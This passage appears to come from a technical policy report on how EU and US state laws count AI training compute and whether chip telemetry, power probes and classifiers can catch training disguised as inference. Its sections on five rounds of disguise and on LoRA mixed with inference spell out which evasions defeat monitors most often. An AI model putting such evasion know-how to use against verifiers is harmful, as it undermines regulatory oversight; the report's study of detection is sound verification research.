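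Developers don't always disclose how much computing a model took, let alone how it divided between these steps. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Alibaba, which has not published the figure for its Qwen models. But operation counts allow a rough estimate. A model with P weights needs about 2P FLOP to write a token and 6P FLOP to learn from one. If it writes k tokens for every token it learns from, the share of operations spent on inference is

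2k / (2k + 6) = k / (k + 3).

When the model is trained on everything it generates, k is 1 and inference is 25% of the operations. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, so k is 10 and inference is 77% of the operations. Inference's share of chip time would probably be higher still, since chips tend to spend more time waiting for memory when generating text.

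A perfect log of this work would show long stretches of forward passes with short bursts of backward passes between them. If the developer used separate chips for the two steps, the chips that generate attempts might run no backward passes for months. The weights on those chips would change with each new version of the model, but the weights on chips serving a chatbot also change when the company updates it.

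California and New York both count reinforcement learning toward the total, but neither definition specifies whether the attempts count or only the updates. The natural reading includes both, because the updates are computed from the attempts. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the original run and 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning with k equal to 10. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ if the attempts count, which is over the threshold, and about 8.2 × 10²⁵ if they don't, which is under it.

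The Commission's rules on synthetic data seem to cover the attempts, including those the developer threw away. The rules are less clear about scoring models: the computing used to train one need not count, but the Commission doesn't exclude the computing used to run it, so the general rule suggests that the computing used to run it counts.

Published optimization methods also exist that use no backward pass at all, so a log without one would not rule out training.

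### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is data that a model generates, often to train another model. The model may generate it months before the training, and a log of the generation would show only inference.

The Commission counts inference used to generate synthetic training data when the data are not publicly accessible, including the computing spent on samples the developer discarded. It does not count the computing behind public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish those data from other public material. It also excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. Suppose a developer runs two identical generation jobs, then keeps a tenth of the text from one for training and abandons the other as a failed experiment. All the computing in the first job counts and none in the second does, although the chips had already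 signed identical records for both.

The rule is hard for honest developers to follow, too. Synthetic text passes through several rounds of filtering and mixing, and a developer may not know which chips produced the text that was kept. Counting all the computation that went into a dataset avoids that problem, but only if someone tracked the dataset from the start.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may train on text the teacher wrote, or learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The student's training log looks like that of any small training run, and the teacher's log shows inference. If the teacher has more than three times as many weights as the student, the teacher uses more operations to write the text than the student uses to train on it.

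Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's forward passes count if the text is private, but the computing used to train the teacher does not. A student can therefore gain much of the ability of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP even though its own total is far lower. Curl argues that California may need to count the teacher's training as well, because otherwise a company could train a large teacher and distill it into a smaller model that is nearly as capable and falls outside the law.

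California's SB 53 limits this loophole. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" under the law, even if it never releases the teacher. If it also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and assess the risks of using the teacher internally. If it released only the student, it could still avoid the public report that SB 53 requires when a company releases a frontier model, because the student would not be one. A different company that distilled the teacher might have no duties under the law.

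As summarized on JD Supra, New York's original act covered models made by distilling a frontier model when the computing cost more than $5 million, and it defined distillation to include training on the larger model's output. The 2026 amendment removed training on output from that definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### Fine-tuning and updates during use

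Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on additional data, often for a specific purpose. A log of fine-tuning would show real training, though usually a small amount, and it is hard to decide whose training total it should count toward.

In the EU, further development by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Other companies that modify a model don't take on a developer's duties if they use less than one-third of the original model's training compute, a threshold given in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Suppose a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer fine-tunes it with 10²³ FLOP, that amount is added to the model's total. If a customer does the same fine-tuning on the same kind of chip, it uses only 1% of the compute needed to reach the threshold, though the logs from the two jobs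 could be identical.

Curl reads SB 53 as counting the original model's compute toward the later developer's total. Airbnb could then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, if training Qwen took more than 10²⁶ operations. It's possible that neither Airbnb nor the state would know whether it did. But if only the later developer's compute counted, companies that build products on open models, such as the code-editor company Cursor, could release models close to the frontier with little oversight.

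A company can also keep training a model on some of its conversations while the model serves customers. If the service that writes 4.3 trillion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion weights trained the model on 1% of those tokens, it would use about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day for training, or 3% of its operations. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before release would then pass the EU's threshold after about 155 days. The log would still show a chip used almost entirely to answer questions.

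It is unclear whether compute used to improve a model after release counts. Recital 111 describes the total as including activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", but the Commission tells developers to monitor their compute throughout a model's life, including after release. It is also unclear whether forward passes run to serve customers count if the company later trains on the answers. Those answers are synthetic text that the company usually keeps private, so the Commission's wording might include the passes that generated them. In this example, that reading would shorten the 155 days to about 116.

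### Text from one site, training at another

Suppose site A runs a model with 500 billion weights and produces 5 trillion tokens of text. This takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 58 days on 1,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Site A never performs a backward pass, and its records correctly list the work as inference. Site B later trains a new model with 200 billion weights on that text, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together the sites use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though neither reaches 10²⁵ alone.

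| Rule | Does site A's computing count toward the new model? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Yes if the text is private, no if it is public | Whether anyone published the text |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Unclear | Whether writing the text was part of "the original training run" |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Possibly irrelevant, since a distilled model could be covered without reaching 10²⁶ | Whether site A ran a frontier model, and what the distillation cost |
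| Proposed US federal rule | Perhaps reportable as an activity "related to training" | Whether site A meant the text for training |

In the EU, counting site A's work would require the new model's developer to notify the Commission within two weeks. The permitted error makes this less clear, because an estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ that is accurate to within 30% is consistent with a true total of 7.7 × 10²⁴.

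The state thresholds are ten times higher, so the question arises under them only for a larger project. With 50 trillion tokens, site A would use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and site B 6 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Under California's law, the model would count as a frontier model only if "the original training run" included preparing its data. An official could defend either reading, and more detailed logs from the two sites would not settle which is correct.

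Where the answer depends on the origin of the text, the verifier needs a record that connects the sites. A usage record like the one for chip 0417 has no field for this. Matching hashes of the text site A produced and the text site B trained on would connect them, but the hashes would differ if site B had removed duplicates or reordered the documents. So the two sites would need to keep a history of the dataset, with a hash at each stage and the program that produced the next one. Linking the usage records themselves is a separate problem, especially when different companies own the chips.

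The closest existing document is the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and identify those models. This might lead a verifier to the model that site A was running. The summary would not show which chips ran that model or how many operations they performed, and it relies on the new model's developer telling the truth.

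### Rules on quantities and rules on purpose

Lawmakers could avoid many of these questions by regulating what a chip can observe. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took this approach in its definition of a "computing cluster". According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the term meant a set of machines joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". An inspector could largely check this from the equipment. At its maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, which is a reason to know about it even if it is currently running a chatbot.

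Rules on quantities are also easier to apply in advance. An operator knows how many chips it owns, but it may not know yet whether it will train on the text it is generating. A regulator can also apply these rules without establishing anyone's intentions. California's legislature gave some weight to this when it told the state's Department of Technology to review SB 53's definitions every year. One criterion is whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027.

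The quantities a chip can measure are only loosely related to lawmakers' concerns. A limit on total operations would apply to the chatbot service about every 116 days, each time it reached another 10²⁶. A limit on backward passes would exempt the chatbot, but it would also exempt site A and most of the computation in reinforcement learning, while covering experiments that never led to a model. Rules based on purpose can exempt a hospital's image-analysis system or a weather model and still cover a distilled model that used little computing. They also let regulators respond to new techniques without rewriting a technical definition each time, which is why the Commission leaves its list of exclusions open to change.

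Any fixed FLOP threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, including those in laws that define training by purpose. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. If that continued for four years, a developer could use 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get a result that takes 10²⁶ today. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

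The AI Act combines the two approaches. A model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have the capabilities that the law is concerned with, but its developer can argue that it lacks them. A rule for chips could work similarly, with a large total obliging the operator to explain what the work was for. The verifier would still need evidence for the explanation, and most explanations would come from honest companies with heavily used chatbots. Curl suggests a different compromise for California, counting all the compute behind a model but applying the law only to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would cover Google and exclude Airbnb, and a regulator could decide most cases from what a company sells, without looking at its chips.

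## Can telemetry reveal training that is disguised as other work?

Many of these rules depend on whether a chip was training, so a verifier with genuine logs has to recognize training even when the operator has disguised it as other work. No single counter is enough, because almost any reading could come from something other than training. But an ordinary training run repeats the same cycle thousands of times, which creates a pattern across several counters read every second. A workload classifier is a statistical model that learns such patterns from labeled examples and estimates what kind of work produced new readings.

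### A classifier with nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier of this kind and then spent five rounds trying to defeat it. They used nine NVML counters: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, multiprocessor clock speed, memory clock speed, and PCIe traffic in each direction. A program read all nine once a second, which does not measurably slow the chip. The readings contain no code, data or weights.

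The researchers made 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models from four generations, ranging from a laptop card to the B200 data-center chip.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image models, language models with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to resemble inference or non-AI work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
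| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining, idle chips |

The paper puts the number of distinct workloads at 162, although its own breakdown by category adds up to 149.

They cut the readings into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each. Most features are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the power readings. Others measure rhythm, such as how closely power at one moment matches power ten seconds earlier. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified each window. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, which a computer chooses using labeled examples. The forest averages its trees' results into an estimated probability that the chip was training.

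To test the forest, they divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The results were:

- an accuracy of 98.2%, which is the share of all windows that the forest classified correctly;
- a recall of 98.9%, which is the share of training windows that it flagged as training;
- a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which is the share of other windows that it wrongly flagged.

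These figures measure how well the forest classifies familiar kinds of work. The test kept all the windows from one run in the same group, but the forest could have learned from other runs of the same kind. Rahman and Tajdari present the result as a baseline without disguises, but it covers 1,396 runs, so it must include most of the disguised ones. When they left out one undisguised workload at a time and tested the forest on it, the average accuracy was 97.6%.

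The random forest stayed accurate on new hardware if it was trained on enough GPU models. After training on eight models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on a ninth. Its accuracy on data-center chips often fell below 50% when it was trained on a single consumer card, so a verifier would need training examples from many kinds of chip.

Patterns in telemetry over time matter more for identifying training than any fixed ratio. Engineers often describe a workload by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and found that 101 (35%) had an arithmetic intensity in the range typical of training. One was the inference stage in which a language model reads a user's prompt, and its arithmetic intensity almost exactly matched that of training.

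### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, the researchers designed new ways to disguise training, measured how well the existing forest detected them, and then retrained it with the new examples. They tested 20 families of disguise in all. The table gives the range of detection rates in each round.

| Round | Class of disguise | Forest trained without disguises | Forest from the previous round | Forest trained on other disguises, including some from the same round |
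|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises for several chips in one server | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

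Once the forest had trained on examples of a particular disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time, in every round.

The last column comes from a leave-one-out test, in which the researchers trained the forest on all but one family of disguises and tested it on the one left out. It detected 95.2% on average across the 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. Detection fell below 90% for five families. Two of them, at 59% and 80%, changed how busy the chip appeared, and a third, at 87%, mixed training into inference. The other two, at 87% and 43%, used knowledge of the classifier.

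Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. This may not hold in real enforcement, because their experiment made the defender's job easier in several ways.

An operator could test several disguises on its own chips and keep the best one, so the lowest detection rates are more relevant than the average over 20 families, which describes an operator who picks a disguise at random. The lowest rates are 59% when the operator doesn't know the classifier and 43% when it does.

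The defender also received labeled examples of every disguise. Outside a laboratory, a verifier would get a labeled example only after catching someone by other means, such as an inspection or a whistleblower, and would have no examples of disguises that went undetected. The column for the previous round's forest better represents the case where an operator invents a disguise after the verifier has deployed its classifier. In round 3, that forest detected about half of the disguised training, slightly less than a forest trained without any disguised examples.

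Learning how the classifier works may not be hard either. Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. But they released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so an operator would have a starting point. An operator with its own chips could also train a similar forest, which might share many of the original's weaknesses.

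The results for several chips are the most encouraging for a verifier. The forest detected all four of those families at least 99.6% of the time when it had not seen them, and at least 72% of the time when it had not been trained on any disguises. The researchers attribute the high rates to the data that chips must exchange at regular points in the cycle when they train one model together. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the forest must have detected these exchanges through their effect on other readings. The tests stopped at eight chips in one server, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips in many servers connected by a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on that scale to remain distinctive, but they have not tested it.

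The researchers wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI. They acknowledge as a limitation that an operator that wrote its own low-level GPU code would have finer control over the readings. Their honest workloads also did not include inference that serves many users at once, which is probably the most common honest use of a large inference fleet. The false-positive rate there could be higher or lower than 3.06%.

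### What a disguise costs

Disguising training usually slows it, because the chip spends time idle or on other work. The paper does not measure these losses for each family, but argues that they would make disguise uneconomic for the largest models. If a disguise left a tenth of each chip's capacity for training, 10,000 chips would need more than three years for a 10²⁶ FLOP run that would otherwise take them 116 days. Finishing on time would require 100,000 chips.

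Hiding training is more practical if the operator has a use for the other nine-tenths of its capacity. A company with a popular chatbot has to run inference anyway, and its customers pay for it. Mixing training into that inference would take some engineering effort and reduce efficiency somewhat, but it would not waste nine-tenths of the company's capacity. The operators best able to train a very large model often also have the most inference to hide the training in.

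Some disguises also increase power use outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power draw at the wall socket during 49 workloads. During undisguised AI and scientific work, it was 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU's own power reading. Four families of disguise kept the main processor busy, which widened the gap to 180 to 230 watts. The GPU's counters don't include this extra power, but a meter on the whole machine's electricity supply would register it.

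### When most alarms are false

An accuracy of 98.2% sounds high enough to act on, but the value of an alarm also depends on how common training is. Suppose that a verifier checks 10,000 windows and that chips were training in 100 of them. With a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the expected result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
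| Other work | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about one in four, are right. In the paper's own tests, 97.4% of the same classifier's alarms were right, but its error rates imply that about 54% of those test windows were training. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of training by 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 3.

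Disguise makes false alarms a larger share of all alarms. If the 100 training windows came from the family that the forest detected 59% of the time, the verifier would get 59 true alarms and the same 303 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be correct. It would also miss 41 training windows instead of one.

The number of false alarms grows with the number of chips. Even without overlap, a day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so 10,000 chips produce 28.8 million windows a day. If none of the chips were training, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would still produce about 880,000 alarms a day.

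#### Repeated observation

A verifier could require alarms in two consecutive windows before acting. If errors in different windows were independent, other work would trigger two false alarms 0.094% of the time, or in 9 of the 9,900 cases, and training would trigger two true ones in about 98 of 100 cases. About 91% of these double alarms would be right. Requiring three would raise the figure to more than 99%.

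But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a chip often does the same kind of work for hours. If a legitimate service has a rhythm that resembles training in one window, it will probably resemble training in the next window too. If 3% of legitimate jobs triggered an alarm in every window and the rest never did, watching for a month would flag the same legitimate jobs as watching for 30 seconds.

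Rahman and Tajdari tested windows of up to two minutes, and accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for every length from 15 seconds up. If the errors came mainly from random variation between seconds, longer windows should have removed more of them. The small improvement is some indirect evidence that many errors come from the type of work, though Rahman and Tajdari do not report how errors cluster within a run.

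The same problem affects detection. A disguise that consistently looks like inference would go undetected in every window, even though a 116-day run gives the verifier about 334,000 windows on each chip. If each window instead had an independent chance of triggering an alarm, even 43%, the operator could not avoid attention. The most useful measure is probably the share of each job's windows that trigger an alarm, compared with the usual share for similar honest jobs. The verifier would then investigate a few unusual jobs instead of hundreds of thousands of windows.

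Investigating a false alarm has lasting value when the same workload keeps triggering it. For example, once a verifier has established that a video-search service is honest, it can give later alarms from that service less weight. But an operator could then make its training look like that service.

#### The choice of threshold

The forest gives each window a probability, and the verifier chooses how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A regulator searching for hidden training might choose a low threshold, because missing a large run would be worse than a false alarm. A cloud provider might choose a higher one to avoid wrongly accusing its customers.

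If 1% of windows are training, the false-positive rate must fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be. A higher threshold could achieve this, but it would also miss more training. Suppose it lowered recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 0.3%. Every 10,000 windows would then produce 90 true alarms and about 30 false ones. Rahman and Tajdari give these error rates for only one threshold, so it is unclear how much a stricter one would reduce recall. Recall would probably fall most for disguised training, because a disguise lowers the probability of training that the forest assigns.

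The probability also needs correcting for the base rate. Because the researchers weighted their examples so that training and other work counted equally, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 only if the two are equally common. If 1% of windows are training, the same output means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

At an AI developer that openly trains on half of its chips, about 97% of alarms would be right, but most would flag training that the developer had already declared. The verifier would want to compare the alarms with the developer's list of declared training jobs and look for any that the list doesn't explain.

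### Can training hide its energy cost?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the energy used in training gives the verifier a lasting advantage. Because of the backward pass, training on a given number of tokens uses about three times as much energy as running the model on them. They reason that an operator can spread this energy use over time or train less, but cannot avoid the extra energy use without giving up the step that changes the weights. They expect energy-based features to become more important as evaders learn to defeat the others.

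The comparison assumes a fixed number of tokens, which the counters don't record. Let e be the energy that a chip needs to run a forward pass on one token. If the chip processes N tokens in inference and trains on M tokens, the energy it uses, apart from its idle power, is roughly

E = e(N + 3M).

Suppose E is enough for 3 million forward passes. The chip may have served 3 million tokens and trained on none, trained on 1 million and served none, or served 1.5 million and trained on half a million. The verifier can't tell which from E alone, because it has one equation with two unknowns.

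If the verifier had a reliable figure for N, perhaps from customers' bills, it could solve for M. With N at 2.4 million, M would be 200,000. But the verifier would also need an accurate value for e, which depends on the size of the model, the number format and how efficiently the operator groups requests. If its value for e could be off by 10% in either direction, its estimate of M could be anywhere from about 110,000 to 310,000.

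Power readings have the same limitation. A chip can run close to its maximum power during training or heavy inference, and the extra computation then makes training take longer without raising the power reading. Rahman and Tajdari do cite a study of Microsoft's data centers that found inference used less power than training. This is useful evidence about operators that aren't disguising their work, but an operator can change its power use on purpose.

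The version of the classifier that the researchers propose for deployment works in two steps. It first uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI at all, then uses only features that describe the shape and rhythm of the readings to decide whether the work is training. The researchers removed absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second step so that the classifier would not depend on particular models or chips, and so that an operator could not fool it by matching a typical level. This also removes total energy, the quantity that the physical argument is about, because energy over a fixed window is average power multiplied by time. The second step relies instead on rhythm, which an operator has more freedom to change.

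In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how many undeclared operations an operator could hide within an energy total. They assumed that the verifier knows the exact energy used and can trust that the declared operations took place.

Whether telemetry can reveal disguised training depends on how much the energy used per operation varies. Measurements on an A100 ran from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the values being multiplied. For 16-bit arithmetic alone, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

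Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that uses 42% of an A100's maximum rate, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That work could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. A verifier has to accept 287 watts as honest, so if the work really draws 144, the operator has 143 watts to spare for hidden work. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest measured energy for 8-bit arithmetic, these 184 watts are enough for about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ hidden operations per second. This is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit speed, but the chip can run them alongside the declared work because it performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

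This worst case overstates the danger because Kimpson and colleagues set every uncertain quantity to the value most favorable to the cheater, and a real job might not achieve all of those values together. The 0.51-picojoule figure also comes from multiplying zeros, which would not train anything. If the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, the limit fell to 0.66 of the chip's capacity. A schedule they constructed to match the energy of honest work hid at least 0.41 of that capacity.

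An energy total alone therefore limits hidden work only loosely. The limit fell to about 0.06 in the strictest case, where the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions. The argument would also be weaker for training methods that use no backward pass, because the threefold ratio would not apply to them.

### Three requirements for trustworthy counters

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. For a cloud customer trying to deceive its provider, this assumption is fairly realistic, because the provider controls the server and reads the counters itself. Proposals for catching training runs split among several cloud providers rely on each provider being able to do this. An operator that owns its chips controls all the software on the server, so Rahman and Tajdari list three features that the hardware would need:

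- The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key rooted in the hardware, and the signing must prevent the operator from replaying old readings or substituting those of another job.
- The hardware must attest the monitoring program, including the classifier, so that the operator can't replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

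Our assumption of intact firmware and secret keys covers most of the first two requirements. As NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence, its utilization and power readings would not meet either requirement. Monfared and colleagues studied timing and memory signals for verifiers without such protection.

The classifier needs to be attested only if it runs on the operator's machine. A verifier could run it elsewhere, but the operator would then have to share a second-by-second record of its chips' activity, which it may consider sensitive. Running the classifier at the operator's site avoids this but puts a copy within the operator's reach. Attestation would show whether anyone had altered that copy, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had read it to learn how to avoid detection.

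### More detailed counters

NVML's counters describe the whole chip, but profilers, the tools engineers use to speed up their code, can measure each kernel separately. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these per-kernel measurements to check claims about the size of a model during inference. A customer who pays for a large model might want evidence that the provider isn't serving a smaller one, and a regulator might want to confirm that a model is below a size limit.

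The method relies on how the number of operations in a matrix multiplication, and the bytes the chip loads for it, depend on the dimensions of the matrices. The project's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on two consumer GPUs and an H100. In these tests, a program searches for a model that would break the claimed limit but still fit the counter readings. If it finds none, it accepts the claim. The tests set the claimed size 25% above or below the true size to measure how often the program is wrong. They also include a case where a provider divides the model's layers into smaller multiplications to make the model look smaller.

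This would fill one of the gaps in the energy argument, because energy per token depends heavily on model size, but it would not show how many tokens the chip processed. The method also checks a claim about inference and was not built to find training. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identified types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, using 24 counters for each kernel.

Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time of detailed profiling at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. This rules out continuous use, but a verifier could profile short samples. Profiling one minute of work per day would take 13 to 54 minutes, or an extra 0.8% to 3.7% of the chip's time. However, the operator would notice the slowdown and so know when the verifier was profiling.

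Future chips could avoid the slowdown by building the monitoring into their hardware. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes placing counters in each multiprocessor and comparing their values with a stored reference for the program that should be running. It estimates that this would have a minimal effect on speed, because the checks happen alongside the computation. The method needs a reference for every approved program, so it is better suited to detecting changes to a known job than to identifying an unknown one.

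### Lessons from cryptocurrency mining

Hidden work on chips was a problem before anyone proposed monitoring AI training. Cryptocurrency miners repeat a fixed calculation until an answer meets a condition set by the currency's network, which then pays them. Criminals have installed mining programs on other people's computers to avoid paying for the hardware and electricity.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) tried to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining using the performance counters built into ordinary processors. They collected 28 measurements ten times a second on two laptops, during the mining of 11 currencies and during 11 other tasks, including video calls, games and scientific simulations. A random forest distinguished mining from other work with an accuracy of 99.9% or more on both laptops, and five seconds of data were enough. It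 also detected mining programs that were not in its training data, as long as they used the same algorithm as one that was. A classifier trained on one processor did not work on a different one.

They did not test disguised mining. They noted that a miner could evade detection by mining less or by running other calculations at the same time, but either would reduce the miner's income, and they assumed that criminals would maximize their profit. The claim that disguised training is uneconomic is similar, but the assumption is safer for mining because a mining program has no value beyond the coins it earns. A company or government that wants a powerful model might accept a large loss of efficiency to get one.

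Mining is also easier to recognize than AI training because the network accepts only answers from its own published algorithm. A miner can add other work around that calculation but can't replace it, whereas an AI developer can change the model, the order of the calculations, the number format and the training method and still end up with a useful model.

In 2021, when miners were buying graphics cards meant for games, NVIDIA began selling cards that detected the mining of Ethereum, then the main currency mined on GPUs, and ran it at about half speed. NVIDIA soon lifted the limit by mistake in a test version of its driver. Over the following year or so, developers of mining software recovered first most and then all of the lost speed.

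Developers could test ways to disguise mining on their own machines, because the card sped up as soon as a disguise got past the limit. Silent monitoring would give no such signal. An operator whose telemetry goes to a verifier might learn that a disguise had failed only when inspectors arrived, unless the operator had a copy of the classifier to test against.

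## Can sensors outside the chip check the log?

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on readings that pass through the operator's software. A verifier could avoid that software by installing its own instrument, such as a current probe on a power cable or a meter on a building's electricity supply. It could also send the chip a puzzle and time the answer. Researchers studied all three ideas in 2026. The operator can't simply edit these measurements of current, power and delay, but the verifier still has to work out what computation produced them.

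### What a separate instrument adds

Even if every log entry is genuine, as we assume, a log contains only what its designers chose to record, so sensors outside the chip can add information. The entry for chip 0417 gave one utilization figure for an hour, while a probe on the power cable can take millions of readings a second. A log also covers only the chips that write one, whereas a meter on a building's electricity supply measures the power drawn by everything in the building, including chips that the operator never declared. And if somebody extracts a signing key, so that log entries may no longer be genuine, the outside sensors still work.

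A chip's log records the values that its firmware observes. A sensor outside the chip gives a verifier a second measurement, so the verifier can rule out any computation that doesn't match both the log and the measurement. The sensor helps only if it distinguishes computations that the log doesn't. For example, an hour of training and an hour of inference might produce the same log entry. If power draw rises and falls once a second during training but irregularly during inference, a power meter can distinguish them. If the operator has made the power draw match too, even a perfectly accurate meter can't distinguish them.

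Power also depends on things other than the computation, such as temperature, cooling and other equipment on the same supply. The verifier therefore has to learn from experiments how each kind of work appears in the power readings.

### A current probe on one GPU

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp report clamping a probe around the cables that power one NVIDIA H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop that detects the magnetic field of a changing current, so the cable doesn't have to be cut. It responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it records fluctuations in the current, not the chip's total power. The equipment took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

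They recorded 930 traces of undisguised work. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They ran each model ten times on each of four workloads: inference, ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning that adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying memory and leaving the chip idle.

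A random forest first classified each trace as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It used 30 features, most of which describe how the signal is spread across frequencies. None depends on the signal's overall strength. On models absent from its training data, the forest correctly labeled 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI work. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

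When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their very high sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 94.6%, because almost all of the signal from AI work lies below 20,000 cycles a second. A permanent probe could probably be much simpler than the one they used.

#### The signature of the optimizer update

Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update. In the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices and reuses each loaded number many times. In the update w − ηg, it does little arithmetic on each weight and gradient before fetching the next. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update. The matrix units spend much of the update waiting, so the current signal becomes quieter and shifts toward lower frequencies. This causes a short dip in every training step, which inference lacks because it has no update.

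#### Four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded 170 traces of each. The table gives the share of these traces that the forest recognized as training. The ranges are 95% intervals that reflect differences between models.

| Class of disguise | Forest trained without disguises | Forest trained on the other three disguises | Forest trained on all four, tested on new models |
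|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update broken into pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The middle column is the best guide to how well the forest would detect a new disguise, although two of the four disguises are closely related. LoRA mixed with inference was the hardest to detect. LoRA updates so few weights that the update lasted only about 50 milliseconds of a five-second recording, so it barely changed features averaged over the whole recording. Rahman and Tajdari's on-chip classifier also had its lowest detection rate, 43%, on this kind of disguise.

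The added rule looks for the dip directly. Let m be the median size of the signal and d its lowest average over any 20 milliseconds. The depth of the dip is

D = 1 − d/m.

If m is 10 and d is 4, D is 0.6. The rule relabels a trace from inference to training if D exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal during the dip lies below 10,000 cycles a second. The frequency condition excludes chips that have gone idle, whose signal is mostly high-frequency noise. The threshold was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on how Gargiulo and Kulp had trained the forest. Traces of LoRA mixed with inference typically had a D of about 0.68.

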